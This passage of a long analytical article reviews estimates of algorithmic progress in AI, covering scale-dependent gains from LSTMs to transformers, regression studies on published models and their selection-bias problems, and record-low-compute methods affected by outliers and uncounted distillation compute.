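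Byrnes objected in a post that an earlier version explained all of Ho and colleagues' estimate while leaving out innovations that must have contributed something, such as those that make long inputs practical. The lower total in the latest version resolves this problem because it leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, and the omitted innovations could account for some of that.

If the reconstruction is roughly right, progress has been much slower for anyone whose compute didn't grow. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be only about 20×, less than the 32× that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to Moore's law over ten years. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, makes a similar comparison with the earlier version's numbers. Between 2017 and 2025, the gain was 21,400× for developers who scaled up along with the field, but only 155× at a constant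 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months for the developers who scaled up and about every 13 months at constant compute, where most of the gain came from the transformer.

### Exponential against one reference, flat against another

Scale dependence also explains how the same history can give several rates of progress. In the earlier example with exponents of 0.05 and 0.06, a developer might adopt the new method at 100,000 times the compute at which the two methods perform equally, then increase compute tenfold every year and change nothing else.

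| Year | Developer's compute | Compute the old method would need | Gain over the old method | Gain over the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^5 | 10^6 | 10× | 1× |
| 1 | 10^6 | 1.6 × 10^7 | 16× | 1× |
| 5 | 10^10 | 10^12 | 100× | 1× |

Efficiency grows by 58% a year when measured against the old method and doesn't grow at all when measured against the new one. Both columns are correct, even though nobody has invented anything since year 0. In Gundlach and colleagues' own example, mixture-of-experts models appear to gain 63% a year over LSTMs for the same reason.

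This means that forecasts of algorithmic progress depend partly on compute growth. Steady progress measured against LSTMs might continue as long as compute kept growing, but it would stop if compute stopped growing, unless someone found a better method. Gundlach and colleagues therefore suggest that the steady historical pace may reflect steady growth in computing budgets, about 4.1× a year for notable models, more than a steady supply of ideas.

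Studies that infer progress from published models often assume that the gains from better algorithms don't depend on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models capability as a straight line against the logarithm of compute and assumes that better algorithms raise the line without making it steeper. It acknowledges that they might make it steeper and leaves the question to future work. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concedes more directly that much of the measured gain may come from scaling up a few scale-dependent changes. The concession carries some weight because Epoch AI's researchers helped produce the 22,000× estimate.

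### The same pattern in classical algorithms

Computer scientists have long known that the value of a better algorithm can depend on the size of the problem. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) studied 113 families of algorithms that give exact answers, such as methods for sorting a list or finding the shortest path through a network. They drew on 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers, and measured each improvement by the number of steps the algorithm takes in the worst case.

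Searching a collection for the item nearest to a given one has improved by 15× for 100 items and by about 4 million× for 100 million. Those figures match a change from checking all n items to taking about log₂ n steps. The median yearly improvement across algorithm families also depends on problem size: 6% for a thousand items, 15% for a million and 28% for a billion. The share of families that improved faster than computer hardware rises from 18% at a thousand items to 43% at a billion.

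Rates of improvement vary even more between algorithm families. Nearly half of the families showed little or no improvement at any size, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. An average rate describes hardly any of them, and Sherry and Thompson warn against generalizing from a few well-known cases.

Classical algorithms are easier to measure because mathematicians can work out the number of steps for any input size n. Nobody can yet derive a neural network's scaling exponent this way, so researchers have to train models at several sizes, fit a curve and hope the curve holds at larger sizes.

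Even in classical computing, an algorithm that scales better isn't always useful in practice. The Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm for multiplying matrices needs fewer steps than competing algorithms on large enough inputs, but its fixed overhead is so large that Sherry and Thompson know of no working implementation. For most algorithm families they could check, though, they found little sign that algorithms that scale better had larger fixed overhead.

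### Methods that look bad in small models

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) had already proposed that some AI methods behave like this. They call an innovation compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if it helps little, or does harm, until the training run is large. From published results, they estimate gains of 20–50× for the transformer and 7–11× for mixture of experts, which they class as compute-dependent, and about 1.7× each for rotary position encoding and layer normalization, which they class as compute-independent.

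The large estimates are rough. The 50× figure for the transformer comes from comparing one model with an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models and is a compute-heavy way to get a better score. The 11× figure for mixture of experts comes from comparing the training times of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, two models from different companies that differ in many other ways.

Sanderson and colleagues also ran experiments on two small versions of GPT-2, measuring how quickly each modified model reached the loss of an unmodified one. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

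| Change | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

The last two rows show forms of attention that use fewer computing resources. Multi-query attention stores less information about earlier tokens, and sparse attention looks at only some of them. Both hurt the smaller model but roughly matched the baseline in the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues take this as support for their framework.

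The support is weak. The two models differ in size by only about a factor of two, and neither method beat the baseline on this measure, so the results provide little evidence about large gains at greater scale. The supposedly compute-independent changes also lost nearly half their combined value in the larger model. One result looks inconsistent as well, because sparse attention in the larger model ended with a lower loss than the baseline (3.418 against 3.542), which should have given a gain of at least 1 under the researchers' rule.

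Their results also disagree with Gundlach and colleagues' about how improvements combine. Multiplying the separate gains of the three helpful changes predicts about 3.65× for the smaller model and 1.92× for the larger one, close to the measured 3.48× and 1.80×. FlashAttention contributes almost nothing to these figures because it saves time by moving data around the chip more efficiently and doesn't reduce FLOP. This is effectively a test of two changes, and it suggests that the gains from some pairs of improvements multiply.

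If the most valuable methods look unpromising in small experiments, a developer would need a lot of compute to discover them as well as to use them. Josephson (2025), who co-wrote the study, draws this conclusion from it in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* Tom Davidson, who helped devise the compute-equivalent gain, has replied that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few organizations can afford the largest runs. Josephson agrees but thinks that a "small" experiment at a leading company might now use hundreds of H100 chips, far more than most independent researchers can get.

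Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer was already several times as efficient as the LSTM at around 10^15 FLOP. Researchers therefore didn't need a huge computer to notice the advantage, though they might have needed one to see how much it would eventually matter.

### Extrapolation and omissions

The weakest part of Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction is how far it extrapolates from the experiments. The largest runs used around 10^17 FLOP, and the 2023 compute budget is about 100,000 times that. The curves fit the data very well, but a good fit over a short range doesn't show that they continue for another five orders of magnitude.

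The researchers tested how much this matters by making the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger. If the curves must still pass through the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranges from 485× to 35,860×. Without that constraint, the range is 17× to 2.16 million×, although that test also changes the losses within the experiments and is probably too pessimistic. In every case the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain, so the claim that scale matters is much better supported than any particular total.

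A 25% error in the gap is plausible. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but much less time on LSTMs, for which Gundlach and colleagues found very little published guidance. They say better settings at every size could improve the LSTM's curve, which is the weak-baseline problem again. They did test one obvious alternative, a two-layer LSTM, but it did worse than their single-layer version.

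Experiments on small models may also understate the gains that Gundlach and colleagues treat as constant across scales. A commenter on *We run out of data in 2028-2031* points out that the ablations found a gain of around 3× on a model of about 3 million parameters, while the NanoGPT speedrun got about 10× on a model of 124 million from what the commenter considers basically the same changes. The comparison is loose because the speedrun also introduced methods that the ablations didn't test, including the Muon optimizer. The evidence is clearer for mixture of experts, which Gundlach and colleagues count as a constant 2×. Forethought cites one study that estimates a gain of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates 20× at 10^20, and in both the gain grows with compute. If these estimates are right, the case for scale dependence is stronger and the 3,360× figure is too low.

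The total doesn't include gains from better data. Gundlach and colleagues report that most older web collections are within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency, but that the makers of one newer collection claim 10×. A factor like the 12× in the *Pretraining progress is mostly data* experiment would close the remaining gap with Ho and colleagues' estimate, although the experiment used benchmark scores and the estimate uses loss. Data gains might not hold at larger scales either. Forethought cites research in which filtering out poor text helps small training runs but hurts those with enough compute.

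The reconstruction also omits post-training, which has driven much of the recent improvement in reasoning. Reinforcement learning can reward correct answers only if the model sometimes produces them, so it probably works badly on models below some level of ability. Forethought therefore expects its gains to depend on scale, but knows of no study that measures them as a function of compute. The reconstruction best explains pretraining loss up to 2023.

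### Whether developers found large-scale methods because they were scaling

Even if past gains did depend on scale, future ones might not. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* sets out the problem with two simple formulas for AI capability, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = A × T

capability = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms always help in the first formula, but in the second they help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. If A and T are both 10, the second formula gives a capability of 100, and raising A to 1,000 changes nothing until T rises too. The paper treats the second formula as an extreme case, but describes the first as conclusively wrong because progress has favoured large scales. "Conclusively" seems too strong for a result that depends on extrapolating over five orders of magnitude, though the direction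 is probably right.

It then offers another explanation for the same history. Developers were buying more compute every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that worked well in large runs. Methods that needed even more compute than they had were of little use to them, and they could not have tested them. If their compute stopped growing, they might work instead on getting more out of small training runs, as some academic laboratories already do. Economists use the term directed technical change for this tendency to invent whatever makes the best use of the resources people have.

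On this view, Gundlach and colleagues measured what developers found while scaling up, which may be a poor guide to what they could find under a fixed budget. The NanoGPT speedrun offers some evidence for this. It cut the FLOP needed to reach a small, fixed target roughly 20- to 30-fold, far more than the 1.3–2.7× that Gundlach and colleagues measured for four well-known changes to the transformer. But most of that cut came from imported or adapted ideas, which researchers had often developed with much larger computers. The speedrun doesn't show how quickly researchers would have found those ideas with only small computers.

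## Statistical estimates from published models

Few researchers can afford to train large models just to compare methods, but anyone can look up models that companies and universities have already trained. Given the performance, training compute and release date of enough models, a regression can estimate how much performance improved with compute and how much with time alone. Researchers count the improvement with time alone as algorithmic progress.

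In its simplest form, the regression is

ln(loss) = a − b × ln(C) − g × t

where C is training compute and t is time in years. The coefficient b measures how fast loss falls as compute grows, and g measures how fast it falls each year at constant compute. A year of progress is then worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(g/b). If b is 0.05, ten times as much compute lowers loss by 11%. If g is 0.055, loss falls by about 5% a year at constant compute, and algorithmic progress is e^1.1, or 3× a year.

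Most of the trouble with these estimates comes from dividing by b, which is small and hard to measure. The same 5% fall in loss would imply progress of 1.7× a year if b were 0.1, and 9× a year if b were 0.025.

### From image classifiers to language models

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, introduced this approach for image classifiers. They argued that the results of retraining studies depend too much on the choice of target. Older methods can reach an easy target with a bit more compute, so newer methods look only slightly better. Older methods might not reach a hard target with any amount of compute, so nearly all the improvement is attributed to newer methods. They calculated that the choice of target could change Hernandez and Brown's rate by about a factor of ten.

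They worked from a collection of 124 classifiers tested on ImageNet and fitted, apart from random error,

accuracy = σ(U) × σ(V)

U = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

V = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × ln(data)

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, a model does badly if it has too little of either compute or data. The central estimates were 0.159 for α_year and 0.154 for α_compute, so a year had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 2.8. Erdil and Besiroglu report a slightly slower rate, with the compute needed halving every nine months. Their 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4 to 25 months, which corresponds to a rate between 8× and 1.4× a year.

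They found no clear improvement over time in how well methods used data, but the dataset was too small to support a strong conclusion. Without prior assumptions to keep the coefficients in a sensible range, about 5% of their resampled datasets gave unrealistic values for the data terms.

Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to language models. They gathered more than 400 models, of which 231 had a known date, size and amount of training data, as well as a loss on one of three standard text collections. They then let each term of the Chinchilla law shrink over time:

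L = (A / N^α) × e^(−α_year × t) + (B / D^β) × e^(−β_year × t)

They left out the floor on the loss because their data couldn't pin it down. The coefficients in the preprint show where the result comes from:

| | Time coefficient | Scaling exponent | Ratio | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of parameters | 0.004 | 0.068 | 0.06 | 1.06× |
| Use of data | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.90 | 2.5× |
| Both | | | 0.96 | 2.6× |

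Compute is proportional to parameters times data, so the two gains multiply. Taken literally, the estimates imply that nearly all the progress came from better data or better use of it, two effects the model can't separate. But neither time coefficient is significantly different from zero on its own. When one estimate goes up, the other goes down, and only their combined effect is reasonably stable. Epoch AI notes that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the gain from data to parameters.

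Ho and colleagues also couldn't determine from their data whether gains depend on scale. They tried about 90 versions of their model and compared how well each predicted results that hadn't been used to fit it. Versions in which the scaling exponents changed over time did about as well as the version they chose, in which they assumed that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

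That assumption also hides an ambiguity in what researchers are measuring. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) distinguishes between the extra compute that 2020 methods would need to match a 2024 result and the compute that 2024 methods would save in matching a 2020 result. The two are equal if gains are the same at every scale, but the first is larger if gains grow with scale.

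### A halving time with several intervals

The central estimate of about eight months has become a standard figure, though the range around it differs between versions of the study:

| Version | Preferred model | Several models pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint | 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5–14.3) | 7.8 months (95% interval 1.5–17.6) |
| Conference paper | 6.1 months (90% interval 3.3–11.3) | 7.5 months (1.7–22.5) |

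The preprint's abstract gives the preferred model's range, "around 5 to 14 months". The conference abstract gives the pooled range, about 2 to 22 months, as a 90% interval, although Ho and colleagues call it a 95% interval in the text. So the apparent jump in uncertainty came mostly from reporting the pooled range instead of the preferred model's. The choice of statistical model was a large source of uncertainty from the start.

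In 2026, Epoch AI listed the estimate, recalculated from updated data, as 3× a year with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×. This interval is much wider than the preprint's main one, but it converts to halving times of about 2 to 20 months, close to the conference paper's pooled range. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, had also found a bug in the study's code, but it had little effect on the numbers.

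The estimate of 22,000× extrapolates a halving time of about seven and a half months over the nine years from 2014 to 2023. Small differences in the halving time change the result greatly over that period. The preprint's 8.4 months would give about 7,400×, and the conference paper's 6.1 months about 210,000×. The pooled interval runs from 28× to more than 10^19×, though Ho and colleagues say there is reason to doubt its upper end. They observed no gain as large as 10,000× in their data. They also warn that the extrapolation ignores scale dependence, which later experiments suggest may explain much of the total.

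The study better supports the more modest claim that growth in compute contributed more to performance than algorithms did. Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the improvement to scaling. Even this estimate depends on separating the effects of compute growth and algorithmic progress, which happened at the same time.

### Compute and calendar time rise together

Suppose every developer uses exactly four times as much compute each year and loss falls by 11.7% a year. Each row of this table fits that history perfectly:

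| Exponent on compute (b) | Fall in loss from 10× compute | Implied algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 7% | 16× a year |
| 0.05 | 11% | 3× a year |
| 0.08 | 17% | 1.2× a year |

A regression can separate the effects of compute and time only if the data include models that depart from the trend of rising compute, such as small models released in later years. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that scaling and better algorithms are hard to separate because they usually arrived together. Their estimate also became very uncertain when they dropped the transformers, which left about half the dataset. The central halving time was 8.8 months, but the interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time would mean that algorithms were getting worse.

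There is a further problem if the developers who depart from the trend also have unusually good or bad methods.

### Whitfill's objection

The equations above assume that everyone has equally good methods in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this would rule out one AI company having better algorithms than another, or than a university. He adds a term ε for how much better a developer's methods are than the average that year. Looking only at data, and ignoring the floor on the loss, the true relationship is

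ln(L) = ln(B) − β × ln(D) − β_year × t − β × ε

Researchers can't observe ε, so they fit the equation without it. This can bias their estimates if ε is related to how much data a developer used. The two probably are related, because developers presumably know something about the quality of their methods, perhaps from small experiments, before they decide how much compute and data to use.

The resulting bias could make the estimated rate of progress too low or too high. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, some of the benefit of their methods looks like a benefit of data. The estimate of β is then too high, and the estimated rate of progress, β_year/β, is too low. If a developer with better methods can beat its rivals without using as much data, the estimated rate is too high.

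Whitfill simulated this with the actual dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' study, setting true progress at 45% a year. The regression gave 16.5% a year when the correlation between better methods and more data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns against taking the exact numbers seriously, since they depend on his assumption about how much methods vary.

He also offers a rough guess at the size of the bias. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the method fixed don't have this problem, and they give a β of about 0.37, compared with Ho and colleagues' estimate of 0.04. If the experiments are right and nothing else differs, the study overstates the rate of progress about ninefold. The correction applies to the exponential rate, so a halving time of eight months would become six years, and 2.8× a year would become about 1.1×.

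A ninefold error is probably too pessimistic. The experimental exponent describes only the part of the loss above a floor, and Ho and colleagues' main model has no floor. On the Chinchilla curve, total loss falls from about 2.60 at 10^20 FLOP to 2.33 at 10^21, an exponent of about 0.05 on compute. Ho and colleagues' coefficients and Kaplan and colleagues' controlled experiments both give about the same value. The experimental exponent may therefore differ from Ho and colleagues' mostly because the two measure different things. However, Ho and colleagues got similar exponents when they added a floor, though they say they couldn't estimate the floor well from their data. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure "very much a first-pass argument", and his general objection doesn't depend on it.

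Anson Ho, the first author of the language-model study, called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's newsletter. He still thinks the compute needed falls severalfold each year, partly because different approaches give similar answers. His best guess is 10× a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. But nearly all the approaches he compares use published models, and Whitfill argues that almost any such estimate can suffer from the same bias. The agreement between the approaches is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their flaws were independent.

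Whitfill suggests running experiments or finding an outside event that changed developers' compute but not the quality of their algorithms. Such events may be hard to find. A chip shortage, for example, also gives developers more reason to work on efficiency.

### Progress measured by the length of tasks

A later study tries to get the effect of compute from models that share a method. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measure performance by METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, and rearrange to get

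growth of algorithms = (growth of horizon ÷ γ) − growth of compute

with all growth rates in natural logarithms. Here γ is the effect of compute on the horizon when the method stays the same. To estimate it, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, from Meta and Alibaba. They got about 0.45, which means that ten times as much compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

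The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, a continuous growth rate of 1.19 a year. Dividing by 0.454 gives 2.62, the combined growth rate of compute and algorithms. If compute grew 4× a year, a continuous rate of 1.39, that leaves 1.23 for algorithms, or progress of 3.4× a year. Whitfill and colleagues calculate 3.5× from the models with compute estimates, with a 95% interval of about 1.9× to 37×.

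This estimate is close to Ho and colleagues' central estimate, and unlike theirs it includes some gains from post-training. It also avoids much of the selection problem in estimating γ. But γ comes from 30 data points in two model families, and the horizons for Qwen are inferred from other benchmarks. The researchers measured Llama's horizons directly on METR's tasks, but ran the tasks less carefully than METR usually does.

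The effect of compute also seemed to level off in the larger models. A lower γ implies faster algorithmic progress. In the example above, a γ of 0.35 would give 7.4× a year and a γ of 0.6 would give 1.8×. The horizons also depend on statistical choices, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data with alternative models.

In the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues, better algorithms come from experiments that use compute, so halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of algorithmic efficiency. If OpenAI's spending follows the company's own projections, they expect AI systems to reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, four years later than the simple trend suggests. The forecast assumes that research labour, human or AI, isn't the limiting factor.

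### Separating developers from the general trend

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, have enough models to drop the assumption that all developers are equally good. They use 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Their regression is

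ln(s / (1 − s)) = β₀ + β_c × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

where s is the score after a correction for guessing. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which allows for the fact that scores can't rise above 100%. The period term captures gains shared by everyone, the developer term captures a company's lasting advantage, and the remainder captures whatever is particular to one model.

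Ten times as much compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, enough to take a score from 50% to 69%. Between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, the shared term raised them by 0.69. Dividing one by the other gives the compute-equivalent gain:

10^(0.69 / 0.79) ≈ 7.5×

The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so this comes to roughly 3.5× a year. But the shared term was already 0.70 in the middle period, between October 2023 and June 2024. If these estimates are right, the whole gain came at the start and shared progress then stopped. That seems unlikely, which is a reason not to extrapolate the yearly rate.

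The gain is also very sensitive to the coefficient on compute. If the shift of 0.69 stayed the same and the coefficient were 0.4, the gain would be about 53×. Given the reported standard error, 0.4 is just outside the 95% interval, which runs from about 0.41 to 1.17. Mertens and colleagues also ran the regression on smaller groups of models, and the implied gains differ just as much:

| Models included | Effect of 10× compute | Shared shift | Implied gain |
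|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 | 0.789 | 0.692 | 7.5× |
| 122 from major developers | 0.885 | 0.307 | 2.2× |
| The 61 of these with less compute | 1.096 | 0.257 | 1.7× |
| The 61 with more compute | 0.467 | 0.799 | 51× |

The shared shifts in the second and third rows aren't statistically distinguishable from zero. The last row is the most relevant to frontier models, but it is based on only 61 models, and developers disclose the least about the compute used for their largest models. On a different benchmark, MATH Level 5, the gain for the full sample was 11×.

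These gains are all much smaller than the growth in compute at the frontier. Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, scored 30.2%. GPT-4.5, the best of the last period, scored 84.6% and used about 5,000 times as much training compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute. In their breakdown of the improvement between these two models, more compute contributed 2.9 log-odds, shared progress 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta 0.3. GPT-4.5 did 1.3 log-odds worse than expected from these contributions, so the overall improvement was about 2.5.

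The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate, and if it is ten times too high, compute contributed 0.79 log-odds less. If GPT-4.5 is replaced with DeepSeek-V3, whose compute is better known, compute accounts for about 1.5 of an improvement of 1.8. With the coefficient of 0.467 found for large models, the 5,000-fold increase in compute would account for 1.7 of the 2.5 log-odds, or about two-thirds. Compute is still the largest contributor, but the 80–90% estimate is less certain than it sounds. The main analysis also excludes reasoning models, because the data don't include the compute they use while reasoning. Mertens and colleagues found that including them made progress at the frontier somewhat less dependent on scale.

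Better methods mattered much more for catching up. Among major developers, the training compute of the smallest model scoring at least 15% fell about 50-fold. Shared progress and company advantages contributed about equally to the drop.

### A 41-fold spread within one company

In the regression, Microsoft's models needed about 60 times less compute than those of small developers to reach a given score, while DeepSeek's needed only 2.3 times less. Some of Microsoft's advantage may come from compute missing from the data. Epoch AI mentions Microsoft's Phi models as an example of efficiency gains from synthetic data, which developers often generate with a larger model.

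The differences between models from the same company are more surprising. After adjusting for compute, period and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th. On MATH Level 5 the factor was 186. Some of this variation must be measurement error, and some exists because the models were built for different purposes. A model tuned for conversation, for example, may do worse on a knowledge test than its compute would suggest.

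With a spread this wide, a regulator can learn very little about a method by comparing one published system that uses it with one that doesn't. A tenfold difference in efficiency would not be unusual even between two systems from the same company and the same months. A method with a true gain of 2× would raise the log-odds by about 0.24, while the 41-fold spread corresponds to 1.27. If the unexplained differences follow a bell curve, a regulator would need around 70 models with the method and 70 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Even then, the result would be reliable only if the developers who adopted the method weren't already better than the rest.

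## The least compute that reaches a given benchmark score

The regressions depend on an assumed relationship between compute, time and performance. Researchers can mostly avoid this assumption by choosing a benchmark score and tracking the least training compute anyone has needed to reach it. This measures catch-up progress directly, and it often gives estimates of 10× a year or more, while the regressions tend to give about 3×. But each trend is based on only a few models, and most of the likely errors make the estimate too high.

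The method has five steps:

1. Choose a capability level, such as a score of at least 30 on some index.
2. List the models that reach it in order of release, with an estimate of each one's training compute.
3. Keep only the record-setters, the models that used less compute than every earlier model on the list.
4. Plot the logarithm of their compute against their release dates and fit a straight line.
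5. Convert the slope into a yearly factor. If the line falls by s powers of ten a year, the compute needed falls by a factor of 10^s.

This method doesn't require estimating a scaling exponent, which caused most of the problems in the regressions. However, its third step eliminates nearly all the models.

### Scher's estimate of 16× to 60× a year

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used this method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He took training compute from Epoch AI's database and performance from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. His main results exclude models whose compute is especially uncertain.

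| Index score of at least | Record-setting models | Period | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 26× |
| 40 | 6 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 16× |
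| 45 | 6 | Feb 2025 – Sep 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 2× |
| 55 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 11× |
| 60 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 6× |

The median is 16× a year, so the compute needed halves every 2.9 months. Scher also calculated a weighted mean of the slopes, which is 57× a year, or a halving time of two months. He gave no weight to the levels with only two record-setters. He gave less weight to the lowest levels, partly because developers rarely build or test very weak models any more.

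The higher figure depends heavily on the level of 45. Its fitted line fell about 300-fold in under seven months, or 30,000× when extrapolated to a year. Without that level, the weighted mean is about 25×. An unweighted mean of all twelve slopes gives 30×, and averaging the yearly factors instead of the slopes gives about 2,500×. The median is probably the best summary, since one extreme line barely changes it.

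The lines for the lowest scores (5, 10, 15 and 20) all start at GPT-4, which scores 21.5, because earlier, weaker models lack either a score or a compute estimate. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, scores 8.3, but its training compute is unknown. If it used much less compute than GPT-4, as seems likely, including it would make the line for a score of 5 less steep.

As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later and beat it with about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, an 11-fold reduction, or 46× a year. The newer model also wrote about seven times as many tokens to answer the index's questions, so it saved training compute partly by using more inference compute. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two models were about equally good before post-training. Scher chose them partly because both were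 near the efficiency frontier, so 46× a year may not be typical.

His overall estimate for the coming year, which also takes earlier research into account, was 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

### Thirty-eight benchmarks on one scale

Because models soon outgrow any single benchmark, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines many tests to get a longer record. If some models took tests A and B and others took B and C, their results on B connect the two groups, so even models with no test in common can go on the same scale. The formula is

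score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is the logistic function. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The researchers fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 then comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 a year.

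To turn this into a rate of algorithmic progress, they assumed that

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from families of models that share a training recipe, then calculated how fast b rose among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of e^(Δb/k), where Δb is the yearly rise in b. With k at 0.168 and Δb at 0.297, that is about 6×.

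This again means dividing by k, which is small and uncertain. The estimate of k came from twelve models in three generations of Meta's Llama family. Llama 2 alone has a k of 0.20, which implies progress of about 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which implies about 20×. The researchers didn't know why Llama 3.1 was so different and had no strong reason to exclude it.

They also tried several other approaches on largely the same data:

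| Approach | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from three Llama generations, following the most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
| The same k, following the models with the best methods | 9× | 3–40× |
| Distilled models included, with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 added | 5× | 2–40× |
| k from all models at once, ignoring release dates | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20× | 7–40× |
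| Record-low compute within a narrow band of capability | 10× | 2–400× |

The 2.7× figure is probably too low. Later models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so ignoring release dates attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. The regression that produced 20× includes release dates, but their effect is, as usual, hard to separate from that of compute.

The last row is close to Scher's method, and its results vary as erratically. The compute needed fell 3× a year for capabilities between 0.9 and 1.2, 400× a year for 1.2 to 1.5, and only 2× a year for the two highest bands. The researchers considered this approach less reliable and put it in an appendix. Scher found that unconvincing because their main approach takes k from only twelve models. That is a fair criticism of the main approach, but it doesn't make the other one more reliable.

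### Five to the power of twelve

The most extreme example in the same paper involves xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about a month later, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. But this drop occurred because two companies with different methods happened to release models one after the other, the less efficient one first, not because algorithms became five times as efficient that month.

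The same thing happened in Scher's data at a score of 45. Grok 3 was the first model to reach it, and about a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which may have used about a tenth of the compute. When he added models with less certain compute estimates, including Grok 4, the line for a score of 50 implied that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.65 × 10^16 a year.

Scher tested how much individual models mattered by removing one record-setter at a time, recalculating the records and fitting the line again. At a score of 15, the rate stayed between 8× and 13× a year. At a score of 10, which had only three record-setters, it ranged from 1.15× to about 10 million×. He concluded that outliers weren't the main reason for the fast rates, which seems right for the scores with more record-setters.

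Errors in the compute estimates tend to make the record too low, because an underestimate can give a model the record, while an overestimate usually only takes it off the list. An early version of Scher's analysis put progress at about 200× a year because of mistaken estimates for a couple of models, which he later corrected. Smaller errors are harder to find. Even if methods never improved, the record would tend to fall as researchers added more models, since eventually one of them would have an estimate that was too low.

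### Distillation and other uncounted compute

Distillation may be the largest source of bias, because compute estimates usually leave out the teacher's training, as in the DistilBERT example. Even a developer who uses an existing teacher has to run it. At 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, a teacher with 100 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10^23 FLOP to generate a trillion tokens. If the student's own training took 10^23 FLOP, counting the compute used to run the teacher would triple the total.

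The gain from distillation may also happen only once. After a developer starts distilling its small models, those models improve only as fast as their teacher models do, unless distillation itself gets better. If many developers adopted distillation during the two and a half years Scher studied, a single large saving would look like a fast yearly rate of progress.

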